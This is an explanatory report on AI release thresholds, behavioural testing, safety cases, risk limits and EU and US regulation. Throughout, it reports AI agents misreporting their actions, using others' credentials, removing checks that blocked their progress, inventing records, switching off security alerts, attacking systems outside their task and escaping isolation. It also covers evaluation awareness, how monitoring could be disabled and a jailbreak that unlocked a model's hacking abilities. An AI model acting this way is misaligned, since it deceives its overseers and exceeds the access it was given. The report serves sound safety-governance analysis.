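On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was a different model from the one that had reached the internet eight days earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes:

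- **Deception:** the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken.
- **Scope authorisation:** it carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The press accounts of the interview don't name the tests or give a passing score. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

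No capability threshold explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking, and its thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether it is honest. The closest thing to a written rule was OpenAI's promise, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. OpenAI had set no cut-off for either, so it appears to have shelved the model on judgement, in line with that promise.

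In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. This time it acted on the bad results, but it also had less to lose. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety problem. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, and OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The case is good evidence that behavioural tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would stop one customers badly wanted.

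OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes it harder to tell what standard the company had applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have been milder. Without the scores and the cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

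### Why behaviour is harder to limit than ability

Testers who want to know whether a model has an ability look for the best it can do, so a few clear successes may be enough. To assess a behaviour, they need to know how often the model will do something without being asked, across all the situations in which people will use it.

The worst behaviour may be so rare that tests miss it. If a model takes a seriously harmful action once in every 10,000 tasks, testers who give it 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will take about 100 harmful actions daily. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. That is feasible for short automated tasks, but very expensive for tasks that take hours.

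OpenAI tries to find rare failures by having other AI agents search for them. They change the task, watch how the model responds and try again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that such searches caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. The method is useful for finding problems, but it doesn't provide a natural cut-off for release, because the number of failures found depends on how hard the agents search. A rule that allowed release only when they found nothing would reward a company for searching less.

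A model's behaviour also depends on the situation. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often the earlier GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its task without being asked. AISI tested a pre-release version in simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Its results put the models in the opposite order to OpenAI's own results.

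| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model attacks surrounding security systems when it faces an extremely hard hacking task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an unrequested attack on targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If a rule had blocked any model that overstepped its task in more than 10% of tests, Astra would have passed OpenAI's test and failed AISI's, while Sol would have done the reverse. The two tests used different tasks and safeguards, and OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks. A less skilled model may attempt just as many attacks but complete fewer, so AISI's figure probably reflects ability as well as a tendency to overstep.

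Even when testers can see what a model did, they may disagree about whether it broke a rule. One of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had understood the instruction to cover the monitoring system's automatic notifications. Testers could classify this as disobedience, a misunderstanding or a badly worded instruction.

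A strict limit can also make a model less useful. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up on tasks early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A model that asked permission before every step would easily meet a limit on unauthorised actions, but few people would want to use it. A company therefore needs to measure unauthorised actions and laziness together, or it may reduce one by making the other worse.

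### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The more obvious worry is the reverse, that a model will behave better than usual in a test and pass.

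This makes a cut-off difficult to set. A safety buffer can allow for a test that makes a model look safer than it is, but here a test might err in either direction. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores may be more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often one will misbehave. That supports comparing a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

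The comparison is less reliable if the new model recognises more tests than the old one, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's account of its methods doesn't include how often any model recognised tests, so readers can't judge how much this might have affected the results. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores may mean that alignment is getting worse. He may be right, though the finding about warnings shows that recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour.

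OpenAI has suggested that a model's recognition of tests should be a reason in itself to stop work. Under guidelines it published in September, developers would track how often a model in training recognises tests and set specific levels at which this would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a limit would apply to the quality of the evidence, because above it a developer could no longer use good behaviour in tests to justify continuing.

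### Safety reviews before release

The guidelines appeared on 28 September in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which safety-critical industries have traditionally used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

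The guidelines combine technical protections with rules about who decides. Under them, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that agents can't alter, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. Automated systems that grade a model's answers should not see its written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

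Staff should also write down how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then each have to approve the run. Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, so that the power to stop a run doesn't lie with one level of management.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Alongside the reviews between stages that it described on 18 November, OpenAI set out protections for each stage:

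- **Research:** OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it no longer relies on a single barrier, and it doesn't connect the training environments for its most advanced models to the live internet.
- **Internal deployment:** staff may let the model use the internet, company messages and code, so isolation protects less. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it for attempts to get round restrictions or send out sensitive data.
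- **External deployment:** OpenAI adds protections against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour on a large scale.

The problems of 2026 occurred at all three stages. The agents broke into Hugging Face during research, the long-running model failed during internal use, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short when OpenAI was preparing to release it. A review before release could have caught only the last in time.

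### How a safety case differs from a threshold

The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A capability threshold usually requires less of developers, since they may continue until a test suggests danger.

| | Capability threshold | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Usually on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, though some rules require the developer to show that it is below the threshold | On the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough for a particular use |
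| Flexibility | Low: it covers the abilities its writers listed | High: it can cover behaviour, new dangers and several safeguards working together |
| Ease of checking | High, if the developer publishes the test, the score and the cut-off | Low: a reader needs the evidence and the expertise to judge the argument |

A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model will not damage anyone else's systems. The developer could support this by arguing that the model can't leave its isolated environment and that monitoring would catch it in time if it did. Each of these claims needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out.

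Suppose isolation fails in 1 run in 100 and monitoring misses 1 escape in 20. If the failures are independent, 1 run in 2,000 leads to an undetected escape. But a model that can break out may also be able to disable the monitoring. If it does so in half of its escapes, the figure rises to about 1 in 190, more than ten times as high. The July agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, so a developer can't assume that its safeguards will fail independently. A good safety case would have to address the possibility that they fail together, which a score on a hacking test would not reveal.

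The flexibility of a safety case is also a weakness. A company under pressure to release a model can write a persuasive argument more easily than it can change a published score, and the pressure Karnofsky described affects arguments as much as risk estimates. A safety case also needs a standard for what is safe enough, because otherwise the company can decide that whatever it has written is sufficient.

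A developer can use both methods and let the threshold determine when it must produce a full safety case. Anthropic has sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model that has already triggered tests for dangerous abilities. In its scenario, the developer also can't rule out that the model deliberately does badly on tests or undermines monitoring. A low score would offer little reassurance, so the developer would have to argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or that it would not try.

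### Letting outsiders check the argument

A safety case is worth more to the public if someone outside the company can examine the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

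Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
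4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If one claim fails, the others may still hold, so Apollo can show which part of the argument is weak. A single pass or fail on a test would give much less information about what to fix.

The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

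The limits matter most for Apollo's third claim, because employees may know about incidents that never reached a formal record. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

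## Thresholds set on estimated risk, and how to divide scarce safety resources

Anyone judging a safety case has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers state that limit in advance, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. For example, a company might promise that a release will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. When the proposal appeared in 2024, no leading developer seemed to have a clear limit of this kind, and companies accepted some risk with every release without saying how much.

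### What other industries tolerate

The simplest measure of a risk is its expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A disaster that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year has an expected harm of 10 deaths. So does an accident that would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 10 chance. Expected harm puts very different dangers into one unit, but many regulators don't treat these two as equal. They set lower probability limits for accidents that would kill more people.

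American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have an average of one such failure per century. British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. They consider a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

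A developer can't simply copy these figures, because they vary so much between industries. According to a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million (British rules on transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels).

Some regulators have instead looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. This would be harder with AI, since much of the value of a scientific advance never appears in a company's revenue.

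### How much danger a model may add

Suppose people make 50 attempts a year at some disaster, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The chance that one succeeds in a given year is 50 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 2,000. If society tolerates 1 in 1,000, a model may at most double the attackers' success rate. In general:

**Largest permitted uplift = tolerated yearly risk ÷ (attempts per year × chance of success per attempt)**

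The result depends heavily on the baseline (the risk that exists without the model), which nobody knows well for rare disasters. The table shows how the result changes if the baseline estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Chance of success per attempt | Yearly risk without the model | Permitted uplift if the total risk may reach 1 in 1,000 | Permitted uplift if the model may add 1 in 2,000 |
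|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times | 11 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | None: the risk is already five times the limit | 1.1 times |

The last column limits the increase in risk, which Koessler and colleagues usually prefer for dangers that exist without AI. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Limiting the increase avoids setting a threshold that no model could ever meet, but the permitted increase still varies tenfold.

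This problem affects any threshold that a company expresses as uplift alone. In its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. That trial measured the quality of written plans, but even a perfect measurement of attackers' success would not have shown whether 2.8 was acceptable. An uplift of 2.8 is well within the limit in the first row of the table and over the limit in the other two.

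A model that makes an attack look easier may also increase the number of attempts, by attracting people who would otherwise never have tried. If it doubles both the success rate and the number of attempts, the yearly risk rises fourfold, to 1 in 500. An uplift trial can't detect the extra attempts because the researchers recruit the participants.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide which disasters it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. If society's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 were split equally among ten kinds of AI disaster, each kind would get 1 in 10,000. The risk in the middle row of the table would then exceed that limit before anyone released a model.

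Competitors' models complicate the baseline further. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that counts the risk it expects from these models as part of the background may behave recklessly partly because it expects others to do so.

### Deciding directly or setting capability thresholds

A company can apply a risk threshold directly to a release. It estimates the risk with its planned safeguards in place and adds more safeguards if the estimate exceeds the threshold. This is the usual practice in other industries.

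Alternatively, the company can use the limit earlier, to work out which abilities would make the risk unacceptable and which safeguards would bring it back down. It then bases its release decisions on ordinary capability tests. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to set general requirements for power plants.

To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, the company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. In the invented example, suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker who reaches a stage has a 10% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, as before. An AI model could double that by raising the chance of completing one stage from 10% to 20%, or every stage to about 11.5%, since 1.15⁵ is roughly 2. The company could turn each of these increases into a capability threshold.

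The small improvement at every stage would be very hard to detect. By the usual statistical formula, a trial would need about 6,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11.5%. Detecting a doubling at a single stage would take about 200 per group. The largest public laboratory trial of AI's help to novices had 153 participants in total. A model could therefore use up the whole allowance without any feasible trial detecting it.

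Koessler and colleagues favour setting capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are so unreliable. This is partly because the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Until the estimates improve, they advise using them as one consideration among several, both when setting capability thresholds and when deciding on releases. A company that exceeded a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

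Risk estimates remain uncertain even if a company uses them only to set capability thresholds. A tenfold error in the baseline carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to notice because staff later see only a test score. The main advantage is that the company can make the estimate before any particular release depends on it and let outsiders challenge it. If it estimated the risk afresh before every release, it would do so under the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. As a safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate.

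Direct estimates of risk are still useful as a check on an outdated list of thresholds. For example, a limit on expected damage applies to hacking even if the company's policy has no hacking threshold, provided somebody thinks to estimate the damage from hacking.

The Frontier Model Forum describes another option, outcome-based thresholds, and cites Meta's framework as the example. The developer names outcomes it will not tolerate and scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This approach focuses on the harm and does not require the developer to express the limit as a probability. But because the model must "uniquely" enable the scenario, a company can discount a danger if an attacker could use other tools instead.

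Companies already publish some risk estimates in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold, so they can't compare it with a limit or with any other risk.

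### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett, who helped to write the 2024 proposal, later led an expert survey on the subject. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published it as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The team invited 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024.

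The respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and the number of people answering fell from about 160 at the start of the survey to about 113 at the end. The table gives the average rating for the statements most relevant to risk thresholds.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a model is over a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deploying it | 1.49 |
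| Companies may downplay risks to stay within the limits | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes these thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Companies should pause if a model is over a capability threshold and they can't add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
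| A model over a risk threshold may not be deployed, as a strict rule | 0.00 |

The experts wanted companies to act on high estimates of risk but did not want the response to be automatic. Support for a strict rule averaged zero, and respondents were probably not split into two opposed camps, since the statement was not among the five on which they disagreed most. They were more willing to require a halt based on a model's abilities. Support for a pause after a model crosses a red line, which the survey defined as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, averaged 1.27.

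Respondents gave less support to using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, the use that Koessler and colleagues recommend most strongly. It scored 0.56, less than half the rating for letting risk thresholds inform deployment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can agree that a threshold should "inform" a decision without committing itself to much.

Private-sector respondents were also less supportive. They averaged −0.08 on a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

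The experts firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43, the lowest rating in the survey). They mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits. The two views are compatible, since a panel could advise a regulator.

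Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey included no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that its detailed questions about them may have implied that they are. One of the 45 participants in a separate public consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey answers also predate the company decisions of 2025 and 2026, including those on Claude Opus 4 and Astra. The survey's 13 questions covered how to set, check and respond to thresholds, but not how to divide effort among different risks.

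### Where the next hour of work helps most

A pass-or-fail rule can help a company judge whether it has done enough about one danger, but is much less useful for deciding which danger its safety staff should work on next.

Koessler and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that risk limits for hacking and for biological weapons can use the same unit, such as expected deaths. They add that a company could use the risk estimates to divide its safety effort consistently without setting any thresholds.

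But the company needs to know how much the work would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers' choices change the odds.

Suppose risk A has an expected harm of 100 and a threshold, while risk B has an expected harm of 60 and no threshold. Ten staff could cut A by 10% or B by 50%. Under the rule, the company assigns them to A and averts 10 units of harm instead of the 30 they could have averted on B. Even if B also had a threshold and both risks exceeded their limits, a manager who started with the larger risk would still choose A.

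It is usually best to divide staff among several problems, because the first people on a problem can do the most productive work. If the company assigns staff in pairs, for example, each extra pair might prevent less harm than the one before.

| Harm averted by | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Fifth pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on A | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
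| Working on B | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

A fifth pair on B would avert only 2 units, while a first pair on A would avert 4. The company therefore does best with eight people on B and two on A, who together avert 32 units.

These choices need less precise estimates than a risk threshold does. If the company must put all ten people on one problem, B is the better choice as long as they can cut that risk by more than about 17%, so the estimate of 50% could be almost three times too high without changing the decision. By contrast, in the example of the 50 attacks, a threefold error in the baseline would be enough to put the world over its limit before any model was released. A company therefore has good reason to estimate risks even if it doesn't trust its numbers enough to set limits with them.

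A defender of the rule can reply that without it, managers might assign the ten people to a new product or the next model instead of safety work. The rule averts 10 for certain, while work on B would avert 30, so the rule averts more harm on average if there is less than a 1 in 3 chance that they would otherwise work on B. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards supports this reply, since a public requirement got many departments to cooperate on work they might have put off.

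A threshold can also stop a release, which reassigning staff cannot do. If ten people can reduce A only from 100 to 90, withholding the model may avert most of the remaining harm and free those people to work on B.

The British nuclear approach combines a firm limit with some attention to costs. B would probably fall between the two limits, where the operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate. A company therefore could not ignore a cheap way to halve the risk. Respondents to the Oxford survey liked this idea (0.90). Critics of the principle call it vague and say it can lead to harmful caution and less innovation.

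A company could also guarantee a minimum number of safety staff and divide them according to where they would help most. Williams and Freund proposed something close to the first part, asking Anthropic to set minimum staffing for its public goals, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. A company would never learn from testing a model that it should spend more time persuading lawmakers, yet that work might reduce the risk from every developer's models.

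### What safety work has cost OpenAI and Anthropic

How resources are divided matters because safety work now takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use compute equal to 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", but the share of OpenAI's total compute must be smaller. If monitored inference made up half of the total, monitoring would add 10%. The compute needed also varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

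The main resource Anthropic has committed is staff. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, a month after reporting that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company had earlier moved about 150 product engineers temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

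Mathur reports that the dozens of technical staff whose move Anthropic announced in November came mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. The more than 100 people who were to follow them included some senior technical leaders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" to the launch of models inside and outside the company. Moving people from teams that make models more capable adds to the company's protective work and may also slow the improvement of its models, so an estimate of what the move achieves should count both effects.

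These moves weaken the defender's reply somewhat. No capability threshold is known to have required them, so a company will sometimes give up a good deal for safety without one. But they came in a year when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, so they are weaker evidence of what managers would do in a year without such incidents, when a rule might matter more.

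OpenAI's experience is also a warning about dividing resources by estimated risk. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the model that escaped was not monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since monitored more broadly, which takes more resources than monitoring only the riskiest runs but does not depend on guessing correctly which runs those are.

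Even for a risk that has a threshold, the most useful safety work may be routine. Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the company ran 133 million chats with contractors without these classifiers. Looking for places where the classifiers were switched off would probably have taken far fewer resources than making them more accurate.

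## Government rules in Europe and the United States

Companies wrote nearly all the rules in the cases so far, and could rewrite them. The European Union, California and New York now require developers to have such rules. In June 2026 the US federal government forced a model off the market without having published any rule about when it would do so.

### The European Union's compute trigger

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the limit. A model with 30 billion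 parameters and the same data would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the limit.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that is dangerous. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). Passing the threshold therefore leads to closer scrutiny but does not by itself stop a release.

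### Risk tiers that the developer defines

The Act leaves open how a developer should assess a model's risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail. Companies can choose to sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused to sign it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might apply the chapter:

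1. The developer identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its current models. It sets out the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will get there.
3. It tests the model, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
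4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only once the risk is acceptable.

The last step requires a developer to stop development and internal use as well as release. A developer that follows the chapter must also include hacking on its list, which Anthropic's policy did not do at the time the company withheld Mythos Preview.

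The developer decides where the tiers begin. In METR's example, a model reaches the hacking tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The example then requires the developer to protect the model's weights against most thieves and check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the code prescribes neither this definition nor these safeguards. Another developer could set its tier at forty-hour challenges. A model that solved 55% of the eight-hour challenges but few of the forty-hour ones would then need identity checks at the first company but not at the second.

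METR warns that the safeguards in its example might be insufficient for their tiers, and that the document might not fully comply with the code. The example still sets a demanding timetable. The imaginary developer runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, and before it gives a model to new teams or gives it new tools. It does a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models on the market, generally every six months.

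Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's assessment of risk, which no outsider can do under company frameworks. How strict the system is will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a company's own definition of acceptable risk.

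### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and neither sets a capability threshold.

| | EU (AI Act and code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
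| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Power to withdraw a risky model | Yes, for the Commission | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The invented model with 300 billion parameters would fall under the European rules and escape both state laws.

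The Californian law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic abilities. A provision that METR quotes also requires them to describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Read literally, this provision would allow a company to comply by explaining that it uses few of these standards and practices.

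The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, or xAI from removing its two numerical limits. But it does make broken promises and false statements punishable, so outsiders no longer have to rely only on embarrassing the developer.

That gives companies a reason to avoid measurable limits. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to weigh all the evidence than a promise never to release a model that answers more than 5% of restricted questions. xAI replaced its numerical limits with an overall judgement six months after SB 53 took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law caused the change, but lawmakers who want measurable limits would probably have to require them.

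New York came closer to an outright prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban when they brought the act closer to California's. The ban contained no test or score, so a court or regulator would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

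President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

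This is a capability threshold in form, but crossing it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. The officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer could then choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

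The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement voluntary only "in form", because it created substantial government machinery around releases. Another clause in the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the administration used one of those powers ten days later.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with its hacking safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

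The letter did not give details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic later said the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

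Anthropic disputed that this showed anything dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable models, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, after losing its best product because of the finding, and the government never published its assessment.

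The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI. According to a summary in the newsletter AI for Humans, a trusted partner found a jailbreak that unlocked the model's hacking abilities, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks also thought it inconsistent for Anthropic to stress the danger of Mythos and then resist. The two accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was, and outsiders have no agreed measure for settling the question.

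On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a recall.

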